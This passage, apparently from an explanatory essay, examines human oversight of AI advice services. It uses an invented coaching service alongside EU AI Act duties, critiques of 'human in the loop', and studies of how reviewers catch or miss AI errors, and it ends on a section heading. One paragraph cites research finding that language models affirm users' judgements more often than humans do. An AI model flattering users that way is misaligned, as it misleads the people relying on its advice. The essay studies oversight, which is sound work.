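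She then looks for the cause in the AI's instructions, which include the line "encourage clients to address problems directly with the person concerned". The company wrote it for quarrels between colleagues. She deletes the line in a test copy and has the AI answer the six conversations again, several times each because its answers vary. In five of them, it stops pushing the client towards a confrontation. It still does in the sixth, so the instruction is the main cause but not the only one.

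She now instructs the AI to ask what the client fears might happen before it suggests talking to the manager, and to mention other routes, such as the personnel department or a union representative. She also adds a rule that passes the conversation to a human coach if the client mentions threats or retaliation.

So far the coach has stayed within the single loop. But suppose the company judges the AI by how many clients report within a week that they have "taken action". The old instruction helped meet that target, and whoever next edits the instructions will be tempted to restore something like it. The coach cannot change the target herself, so she moves to the double loop by taking the six conversations to the director and asking whether the service should be pushing clients to act at all.

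Before releasing the change, she tests it on old conversations: the six faulty ones, the 144 sound ones about managers and 100 on other subjects. She adds some from the previous month that she did not look at while writing the instruction, because a rule tailored to six cases may fail on others. Only she sees the new replies. The question about risk now appears in the replies to all six faulty conversations, but also in 30 replies to people with trivial disagreements, such as one about the time of a weekly meeting, where it sounds alarming. She narrows the instruction and repeats the test. She still doesn't know how the clients would have answered the new question, or whether the rest of the conversation would have gone better.

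She releases the new version on Monday and keeps the old one in case she has to restore it. She could have tried it on a tenth of clients first, but that would have produced only about 15 relevant replies in a week. Those might have revealed an obvious mistake, but they could hardly have shown that the fault was fixed.

For the next four weeks, she spends two and a half hours a week reading every reply about a conflict with a manager. She finds three faults of this kind, compared with the 24 she would expect at the old rate. But the escalation rule also sends the human coaches 15 more conversations a week, and some of those clients wait two days for an answer. The company must either provide more coaches or narrow the rule, so the check leads to another cycle. Real services can easily stop partway through this process, as in the study by Faas and colleagues, where the tutors' weekly feedback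 led to only one update.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
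- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These abilities must be appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. The article requires approval of each output only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. For these systems, two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

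This supports Baum and Laux's reading of oversight as an on-the-loop role. They define an overseer as someone prepared and able to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. They read the wording of GDPR Article 22 as a formal demand for a human in the decision. A person who clicks "approve" on everything meets that demand but reduces no risk. A trained overseer with the power to stop the system may protect people better, even though she does not review most decisions.

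They compare a capable overseer with an inattentive approver, which does not establish that the overseer would do better than an approver with the time and training to read each case. Some on-the-loop arrangements would also fail to satisfy Article 14. The coach's Friday review alone fits it poorly because she sees replies only after clients have received them, too late to override any. A high-risk service would probably need someone who could also act on individual cases.

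Many people still use the older term "human in the loop" to describe the duty. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, describes the Act as requiring one and complains that nobody explains who this person is or how companies should comply. The complaint about compliance has some basis, since *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reports that it is hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough.

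The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the company's own duties when it uses a high-risk system. The company must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using the system on them. The duties to monitor, keep logs and suspend use resemble the coach's review cycle far more than her approval queue.

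### When coaching counts as high-risk

Most AI coaching would not fall under these rules. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a stand-alone system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. Adding a human approver does not change that classification. The table applies Annex III to some typical services.

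| What the AI does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Advises an employee about her manager and reports nothing to the employer | Probably not |
| Rates employees' readiness for promotion, for their managers to use | Yes, under employment |
| Explains fractions to a pupil who asks | Probably not |
| Marks pupils' work in a school, or uses their results to steer what they learn next | Yes, under education |
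| Explains benefit rules to a charity's advisers | Probably not |
| Assesses for a public authority whether someone qualifies for a benefit | Yes, under essential services |

A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, for example by rating employees' readiness. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, warns employers that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes it. Some designs are illegal whatever oversight the company adds, generally including an AI coach that infers employees' emotions from their voices.

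Redesigning the process can change a system's legal position. If the company reconfigured its AI coach to send managers a readiness score, it would give an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, the company would then count as the provider, with all the provider's obligations. An overseer who may rewrite instructions therefore needs to know which changes a lawyer must review first.

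Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Certain deployers must also assess an Annex III system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Commission is collecting comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

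### The clients who come before the repair

The main objection to process review is that faulty advice can harm clients before the coach repairs the process. The woman on probation gains nothing from the new instruction if she has already confronted her manager and lost her job. If the fault in the advice about managers lasted five weeks, 30 clients received bad advice so that later clients could receive better advice, and nobody asked for their consent.

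Supporters answer that approval also leaves some clients unprotected. Suppose an approver catches half of these faults and nobody changes the instruction. Three bad replies a week then reach clients for as long as the service runs. With process review, six a week reach them for five weeks and fewer than one a week after that. On these invented figures, from the twelfth week on, process review has let through fewer bad replies in total.

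A lower total does not compensate the 30 clients, however, and some of them may have suffered more than all the later clients would have. The objection is strongest where harm is quick and hard to undo, and where the company could have known in advance that the subject was dangerous. The company can at least use its logs to find the 30, tell them that the advice was incomplete and offer them a human coach. That helps only if a client has not yet spoken to her manager, and some may have done so the same afternoon.

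## The case that neither arrangement is enough by itself

Process review came too late for the woman on probation if she had already confronted her manager. An approval desk might not have helped her either, because a tired coach could have approved the same reply. Several critics conclude that a service should not depend on either arrangement alone, but they disagree about what is missing: proof that the oversight works, a fair division of blame, an honest description of what the human overseer does, or good working relations around that person.

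### Green's two objections

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, or require their involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them rest on the assumption that people can oversee an algorithm effectively, and that the evidence suggests they cannot. People accept bad advice from algorithms and override good advice, and neither training nor better design has reliably prevented this. He also points to overseers' tight schedules and heavy caseloads, in comments to the *Financial Times* quoted by the Ford School (2025).

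His other objection is that such policies make flawed systems acceptable. An agency can justify adopting a poor algorithm by saying that an official will catch its mistakes, and both the agency and the vendor can blame that official when something goes wrong. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Sentencing judges had to make allowance for a formula that the vendor kept secret.

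The same thing could happen in the coaching service. The director would never release an AI that offers time-management tips to victims of bullying, but the provider assures him that a qualified coach will approve every reply, and he signs the contract. If the coach then misses half of the bad replies, the promise of review has exposed employees to bad advice they would not otherwise have received. Governments still make this promise. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds that a human in the loop is "quickly becoming the default answer" in American rules for public-sector AI.

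Green uses "human oversight" narrowly, for a person's judgement at the moment of a single decision, so his evidence counts more against approving each reply than against the Friday review. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen also doubt on-the-loop oversight in Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021). They argue that supervisors of autonomous systems get bored, that the systems act too fast for anyone to intervene, and that automation erodes the skills an overseer needs. Mitchell and colleagues also see this danger to skills in AI agents. Speed matters little to a coach who reads last week's logs, but boredom is a problem when 99 replies in a hundred are sound. Leins and Kaspersen argue that a service should first ask whether to automate the task at all.

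### Evidence before launch

Green wants "institutional oversight" to replace human oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for a given decision and produce empirical evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Monitoring would continue after launch. People could still check individual decisions, but only where evidence shows that their checking helps.

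Whether an algorithm is appropriate depends partly on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The coaching company might therefore accept AI advice on sleeping before a presentation but not on whether to report a bully.

To test its approval desk, the company could have coaches review 4,000 AI replies over two trial weeks, at the planned pace but without sending any to clients. Suppose independent experts have already found 40 of the replies to be faulty. If the coaches stop 24 of those, their catch rate is 60%, and at that rate about eight of the usual 20 faulty replies would reach clients each week after launch. The director would have to defend that number or keep the AI off the subjects where coaches miss the most faulty replies. Coaches who know they are in a trial may read more carefully than they will six months later, so the company would need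 to repeat the test.

The public part of Green's remedy is harder to apply to companies. Green extends much of his argument beyond government, but a company has no voters to consult. The nearest equivalent would be employees' representatives, whom management could often overrule.

Requiring evidence also delays useful tools. Sargeant found no public evaluation for most of the British tools she counted, so such a requirement might have delayed many of them and the help they give clients. Still, a two-week trial costs little compared with running a service that will send 104,000 replies a year.

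### The person who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's two main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the designers had not given them the reading they needed, and the managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble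 with a clogged pipe.

The approval desk could put a coach in a similar position. Suppose the bullied man follows the AI's time-management tips, falls ill and complains. The log contains the coach's name and the 20 seconds she spent on the reply, but not the name of the director who set her quota. Approval makes someone answerable for the advice, as its supporters claim, but that may be the wrong person. People may also blame the coach who reads logs, because she is "responsible for AI quality", even if she reported the fault in March and the director postponed the repair.

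Elish's argument implies that the company should hold people responsible in proportion to their control. It could record who set the quota and who accepted or refused each of the reviewer's recommendations. The accidents she discusses show how blame comes to be misplaced, but not how often this happens.

### What "human in the loop" conceals

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the metaphor of a human "in the loop". When someone operates a robot from a distance, information flows from its sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to its motors, so an operator who joins that circuit is in a loop. An AI that assesses loan applications has no such return path, because its information comes from many sources and the decision does not routinely go back to them. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" also means informing them without expecting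 them to act. A customer who hears that an AI has a human in the loop may therefore think that person controls its decisions when they are only kept informed.

Wilson and colleagues compare this to greenwashing, in which a company describes its environmental impact in flattering terms. They would ask whether the human contributes while the AI is learning or while it is in use, what effect the human has, and what evidence supports the claim. On this view, the coaching company should drop "human in the loop" from its brochure, and could say instead that a coach reads each reply for about a minute and stopped 24 of 40 faulty replies in a trial.

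Their paper is a short argument about language and contains no new data on oversight. The complaint about the missing return path applies more to the approval desk than to process review, where the coach's Friday findings do return to the AI as new instructions. But the advice about the brochure applies to both, because a company can just as easily advertise a "human on the loop" whose findings nobody uses.

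### The people around the overseer

A company could describe its coach's work honestly and still leave her to do it alone. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use an AI, and on their relationships with its developers and with the people their decisions affect. She draws on sociological research in which expertise arises from people working together and is not just what each of them knows.

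AI can weaken these relationships by making it seem unnecessary to ask a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred and trusted models that behaved this way. She expects professionals who rely on such systems to consult each other less and tolerate criticism less. Her prediction is about workplaces, and the findings she cites do not measure how well anyone oversees an AI.

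With Caddy, supervisors now approve drafts instead of answering trainees themselves. If a supervisor no longer asks the trainee about the client's partner or rent, both may learn less from the case, even when the answer is correct. Caddy would be a good place to test this.

A service that followed Banks would have its coaches discuss doubtful replies with each other and would bring in the provider's developers to watch the coaches work. It would also let the coaches hear from clients whether the conversation with the manager went well, which neither an approval queue nor a log is likely to show.

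### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Other researchers accept much of this criticism and ask what an overseer would need to succeed. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight. They argue that an overseer can do this only if she has causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation to see what she should do), self-control (she can keep her attention on the task and carry out her decisions) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). Both coaches in the invented service have trouble meeting these conditions.

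| Condition | Coach with 2,000 replies to approve | Coach who reads logs on Fridays |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can stop any reply before it goes out, but cannot change the AI's instructions | Cannot recall a reply, but can prevent the next one if the company lets her change the instructions |
| Epistemic access | Has a minute per reply and may know little about the client | Reads whole conversations and sees patterns, but rarely learns what happened to the client |
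| Self-control | Loses concentration long before the last reply | Works at her own pace, but still reads mostly sound replies |
| Fitting intentions | Wants to protect clients, but also to empty the queue | Wants to find faults, but perhaps not in instructions she wrote herself |

Some oversight powers have no effect in practice. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options" and give the example of a stop button that does not work. The approver's reject button would also be a pseudo-option if a manager released every rejected reply an hour later. Accountability can also weaken oversight. A duty to explain her decisions may make the coach more careful, but if she has to write a report for each rejection and none for an approval, she may approve doubtful replies.

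Sterz and colleagues require the same three conditions, power, knowledge and self-control, for moral responsibility. We can use these conditions to recognise Elish's crumple zone. If the coach's workload left her no realistic chance of noticing that a reply was faulty, she was not morally responsible for stopping it, even though her name is in the log. The company that set the workload may well have been responsible.

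Melanie Fink similarly assesses oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Leiden University (2026) reports that Fink warns against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer.

These conditions help explain why overseers fail, but each is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues don't say how much of each is enough. A company could judge that its coach meets every condition and still not know how many faults she misses. It would need a trial like Green's to find out.

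### Oversight in layers

One person can rarely meet all four conditions for every kind of fault, so *Keeping an Eye on AI* divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs, systemic overseers change the AI or the way people use it, and compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. In its radiology example, the radiologist, the clinical safety officer, the governance committee and the clinical lead carry out these tasks.

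The radiologist's counterpart in the coaching service is a coach who handles sensitive conversations and can stop a reply. Suppose the AI urges a frightened employee to confront his manager. The coach corrects the reply and reports it to the Friday reviewer, whose role corresponds to the clinical safety officer's. The reviewer finds five more like it. A committee then bars the AI from advising on conflicts with managers, just as the hospital's committee can restrict its tool to certain groups of patients. If the committee cannot meet for two weeks, the head of coaching can suspend the AI's advice on that subject the same afternoon and inform the provider, as the clinical lead would inform the vendor.

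Whether this answers Green depends on how much the layers differ. Suppose the company had three coaches review every reply, which would take 100 hours a week, and each caught half of the faults. If their mistakes were independent, two or three of the week's 20 faulty replies would get past all three. But perhaps ten of the faults can't be detected from the reply alone, because the client left out something important. Each coach could then catch half of the faults by catching the other ten, and the ten hidden faults would reach clients however many coaches the company hired.

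The hospital's layers have different information and different powers. This answers part of Green's objection about human ability, since nobody has to catch everything from a single case. But people can rely on each other too much. When the researchers applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two designated overseers.

They also applied it to air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises clarified who was responsible for what but did not measure whether layered oversight prevents harm. The framework also does not independently confirm the other constructive proposals, because Kevin Baum co-wrote this paper, the one by Sterz and colleagues, and the one with Laux.

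Adding layers does less to answer Green's objection that oversight legitimises flawed systems, and may strengthen it. A director who would buy a poor AI because one coach checks it may buy it more readily if a safety officer and a committee check it too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* acknowledges that oversight can create an illusion of control and make scapegoats of overseers, but it does not settle what should happen where meaningful oversight is not achievable. Under Green's rule, the algorithm would not be used in that case. The coaching service's committee could do the job he has in mind if it met before launch, saw the results of the trial and had the authority to refuse. If it first meets after the company has signed a three-year contract, it will probably look for reasons to keep the AI.

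## Whether reviewers of single cases catch the AI's errors

Case review protects clients only from the faults the reviewer notices. If the coach in the invented service catches 60% of the week's 20 faulty replies, she stops 12 and lets eight through. At one minute per reply, she spends nearly three hours reviewing for each faulty reply she stops.

She could also read faster or more slowly. The table shows what might happen, using guesses for the catch rates.

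| Time per reply | Hours a week | Catch rate | Faulty replies that reach clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 11 | 20% | 16 |
| 1 minute | 33 | 60% | 8 |
| 2 minutes | 67 | 75% | 5 |
| 5 minutes | 167 | 85% | 3 |

On these figures, going from one minute to two takes 33 more hours and stops three more faults, or 11 hours per fault. Going from two minutes to five takes another 100 hours and stops only two more. At some point the company would do better to spend the hours finding out why the AI makes these mistakes.

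The coach can also do harm by turning a sound reply into a faulty one. If she spoils 12 of the 1,980 sound replies each week (0.6%), clients receive as many faulty replies as they would have without her review. A test of reviewers should therefore count both the errors they catch and the right answers they spoil. This is easiest in fields such as medicine, where researchers can test reviewers on cases with known correct answers.

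### Physicians with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested 48 physicians, 18 of whom were final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that its reliability fell over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

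Half of the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the sound first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is supposed to make people form their own view before the AI can influence them.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so every correct answer there was an override, and the physicians caught 58% of the AI's errors. That is close to the 60% in the coaching example, but someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would have caught about half.

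Having physicians make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, those who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The initial answers of those who judged first had not become significantly worse over the four blocks, so some of them must have had the right answer and given it up when the AI disagreed.

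Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led physicians to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

A real AI's performance would rarely collapse within 40 cases, and the mismatched pictures make it hard to say what caused the poor results in the last block. The physicians also saw no patient and had no medical history. A coach who can read a whole conversation has more information, and may notice that time-management tips are the wrong answer for a man who is being bullied. But she sees one fault in a hundred replies, whereas the physicians' AI was wrong in at least one case in ten, so she has less reason to stay alert.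 The 58% is therefore a poor guide to the share of errors she would catch. For a coaching service, the more worrying result is that trained people gave up correct judgements because a system with a good reputation gave a different answer.

An earlier experiment with mammograms, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found an even larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers made up the suggestions and chose the error rate, so the results do not describe any AI that hospitals use. But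 they suggest that a company should have its most experienced coaches approve the AI's advice, and that even those coaches may miss half of its errors.

### Tutors who edit an AI's messages

Tutoring is much closer to coaching than reading scans is. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. The trial used Eedi's online mathematics platform and LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. When a pupil in the tutoring group answered the first question on a topic incorrectly, the platform opened a chat and chose at random whether a human tutor would write the messages or supervise LearnLM. A supervising tutor had to approve each of LearnLM's messages, or edit or rewrite it until she would have been happy to send it as her own. The control group received only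 written hints.

The 17 tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged and edited the other 926. Many of the edits were small, such as deleting an emoji. The most common reason for an edit, at 44%, was the pace of the conversation. LearnLM tended to ask pupils to explain their reasoning, and it sometimes kept asking after they had found the answer and wanted to move on. Another 34% of the edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and about 20% changed its tone.

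As the paper describes it, the researchers' check after the trial covered only the drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten. They found no harmful drafts and five with factual errors, all of which the tutors had corrected. In one, LearnLM treated 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the tutor changed it to 3. The check would have missed any errors in the 2,691 drafts that tutors approved unchanged, so it doesn't show what share of LearnLM's errors the tutors caught.

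Checking a sample of those drafts would give only a rough estimate of how many errors the tutors missed. Suppose independent teachers read 300 of them at random and found no errors. The true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, the tutors would have missed about 27 errors, and the five they caught would be only 16% of the total of 32.

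In a trial run by the companies behind it, supervised LearnLM taught pupils about as well as a human tutor, and possibly better. When pupils tried the same question again, 93% of those with LearnLM got it right, compared with 91% of those with a human tutor and 65% of those given a written hint. On the first question of the next topic, the figures were 66%, 61% and 56%. LearnLM's lead over human tutors on that question was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a deficit of 1.4 points to a lead of 12.4.

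No group of pupils used LearnLM without a supervisor, so the trial cannot show what the tutors added. If factual errors were as rare as the count suggests, the tutors probably contributed more by noticing when a pupil was getting frustrated than by correcting facts. A coach could similarly notice when a reply about a missed promotion is free of mistakes but contains too many questions for someone who is upset.

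The researchers also ran an informal test of how many sessions a tutor could handle, with six tutors playing the pupils. Supervised sessions took longer than unaided ones (5.1 minutes instead of 3.9), but a tutor could manage more of them at once. Estimated output rose from 35 to 41 sessions an hour, and the cost of a session fell from about £1.00 to £0.86. LearnLM's computing accounted for less than half a penny of that. Nearly all the rest was the tutor's time, so providers have an obvious reason to question whether they still need the tutor.

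### Overrides in Poland and Allegheny County

Experiments cannot reproduce the pressures of an ordinary working day in a public office. Two older systems offer some evidence of how reviewers perform under those pressures, but not of how they perform with today's AI.

In 2014 Poland introduced a scoring system in its job centres that used 24 pieces of information to sort unemployed people into three groups. A person's group determined what help they could apply for. About 30% ended up in the third group, which in practice got little help. Clerks could overrule the computer's result, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicate that they did so in just under one case in a hundred. Most clerks lacked the time to consider each decision in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned an override.

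Although the clerks stayed silent, 44% of local job centres said in an official evaluation that the profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. In many offices staff effectively left the decision to the computer, while in others they treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, concludes that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shape how well frontline staff can oversee such a tool. Earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human attention, but a clerk may also know that a profile is wrong and leave it unchanged for fear of a reprimand.

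Five years of individual review did not correct the system's scoring rules. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and residents of rural areas were more likely to be placed in the third group. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that the law itself should have specified which data the system could use, and the government withdrew the system in 2019.

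Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20 for most families, based on the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal was very high, the system labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. A technical fault corrupted some of the data behind the scores, so staff saw some wrong scores for months. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses this period to compare their decisions with the scores they should have seen.

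The staff investigated 66% of the cases that the system labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. When they sent one of these underrated cases for investigation, social workers went on to provide services to the family more than half of the time, compared with 15% for other cases in the same range.

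The comparison shows only that staff could distinguish some wrong scores from right ones. It does not show that they caught 43% of mistaken labels, because a "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the tool would have calculated with the right data, and a family with a lower score may still need a visit.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point to two likely reasons. The staff had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, so they did not depend on the score for information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the tool. The data end in December 2017, so it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. The county had repaired the fault by the time the study appeared.

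Both systems made disagreeing with the AI burdensome, but the hotline workers had their own evidence and used it. The two cases differ in too many other ways to prove that this difference was decisive, but it fits the argument that an approver needs facts that the AI's answer does not contain.

### When review lowers accuracy

A reviewer who catches some errors can still make a service worse overall. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than a hundred studies. According to Wilson and colleagues' summary of the findings, people working with an AI performed worse on average than the better of the two would have alone. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two reduced performance when the AI was better than the human, and improved it when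 the human was better.

A little algebra helps explain why a better AI is harder to improve on. Let *a* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *s* the share of right answers that she spoils. Suppose also that she replaces each error she catches with a right answer. After her review, the share of right answers is:

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Her review improves on the AI alone only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *as*. If she catches 60% of the AI's errors and the AI is right 80% of the time, she can spoil up to 15% of its right answers before she does more harm than good. If the AI is right 99% of the time, as in the coaching service, she can spoil only 0.6%, because she has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil.

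In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was right in 90% of cases, while the physicians who used it were right in 81%. They would have done better to accept all its recommendations. However many of its errors they caught, they must have rejected roughly a tenth or more of its correct answers.

People can also fail to use good advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five heart specialists assessed 200 ultrasound recordings for a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. On their own, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases. An AI then rated every severe case as highly likely to be severe, but the specialists' error rate fell only slightly. Most of their mistakes were on a type of severe case that is harder to recognise, and they often kept their original diagnosis even though the AI had identified the case correctly. The AI did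 make their reports faster and more consistent.

It is unclear how far the meta-analysis applies to coaching. Approving or rejecting a reply is a decision, but rewriting it is closer to creation, where the studies found gains. The tutors who supervised LearnLM did both. The studies are also at least two years old, so most must have tested weaker systems than those available now. If the pattern holds, a reviewer who decides case by case is more likely to lower accuracy when the system is stronger.

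De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that some people have called for complete automation in response to evidence that humans in the loop do not always improve decisions. The argument is that if review causes clients to receive more wrong answers, the service is paying to make its advice worse, and clients also wait longer for it. An organisation that keeps the reviewer anyway would need to explain how its clients benefit.

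A reviewer might still be worth having as protection against a breakdown. When the AI in the heart-sound trial was wrong every time, the physicians still got 58% of the cases right. Suppose an AI is either 90% accurate or always wrong. On the trial's figures, review lowers accuracy by about nine percentage points when the AI works and raises it by 58 when it is broken. Review would then raise average accuracy only if the AI was broken more than about an eighth of the time, and few organisations would keep using such an AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to notice a malfunction, because they can monitor results across many patients.

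A better reply is that accuracy is not the reviewer's only purpose. Supporters of case review argue that someone may have to be accountable for immigration advice, and that a person facing eviction may be owed another human's attention. Accuracy figures also leave out some of what a good reviewer does. Most of the tutors' edits changed the pace or tone of a message, and an audit of factual errors would not count those changes.

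Reasons other than accuracy, such as giving clients human attention, do not justify every human approval step. A coach who spends 20 seconds on a reply gives the client very little attention. A company that keeps a reviewer for such a reason should check that she has the time and information to do that job. It should also know how many errors she adds or misses, because clients will assume that she makes the advice safer.

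### Approval rates and planted errors

Most organisations cannot tell from their records how well their reviewers perform. The easiest figure to obtain is the approval rate, which was 74% for LearnLM's drafts, 80% for Caddy's and just over 99% for the profiles in Poland. A high rate could mean that the AI is good or that the reviewers approve whatever they see.

Suppose the coach approves 99% of the replies and rejects 20 a week, each for a good reason. The AI may have made 20 mistakes, all of which she caught, or 200, of which 180 reached clients. The log would look the same in both cases. Measuring how long she spends on each reply would help a little, since nobody can judge a long conversation in three seconds, but spending a minute on a reply doesn't mean she was paying attention to it.

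In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) proposes mixing known errors into the work and measuring how many the reviewers catch. He calls an untested review step "a signature". The heart-sound and mammogram experiments measured how people respond to wrong advice in much the same way, but a company would plant the errors during normal work, when reviewers are as tired and hurried as usual. Neely's short essay offers no results from such a test.

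At the coaching service, an experienced coach could write ten faulty replies a week to invented clients and place them in the reviewer's queue. No real client would receive one, even if the reviewer approved it. After ten weeks, the reviewer would have seen 100 planted errors. If she stopped 60 of them, the company could estimate her catch rate at 60%, give or take about ten percentage points. An estimate from a single week would be much less precise, because six out of ten would be compatible with a true rate of anything from about 30% to more than 80%.

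The company could then estimate how many real errors she misses. If she stops 12 real errors a week and catches 60% of the planted ones, the AI is probably making about 20 a week, with eight reaching clients. If she stops 20 a week but catches only 10% of the planted errors, the AI is probably making about 200. A coach who rejects replies at random would stop about one planted error in a hundred.

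These estimates depend on the planted errors being as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are too obvious, such as a reply that tells an employee to punch her manager, the estimates will overstate how many real errors the reviewer catches. A better method is to reuse faults that the company has already found in old conversations, with the personal details changed, though this still leaves out the kinds of fault that nobody has noticed. Planting ten errors a week also raises the share of faulty replies from 1% to about 1.5%, which may make the reviewer more alert than usual.

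The test must also include sound replies, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. A second coach could take a sample of the replies that the reviewer changed or rejected and judge whether the AI's version or the reviewer's was better, without knowing which was which. The company should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not which replies contain them. If it uses the results mainly to discipline reviewers, they may start rejecting every doubtful reply to protect themselves, and clients would then wait longer and get worse answers.

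Neely also proposes that organisations set thresholds at which the AI must defer to a human. Suppose the coach catches 45 of 50 planted errors in replies about sleep and presentations but only 20 of 50 in replies about bullying. Her approval then offers the least protection on bullying, where a mistake could do the most harm. The company could give her longer to read those conversations and test her again, or it could have a human coach write the replies instead of the AI.

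## Whether reviewers of the process find and repair faults in time

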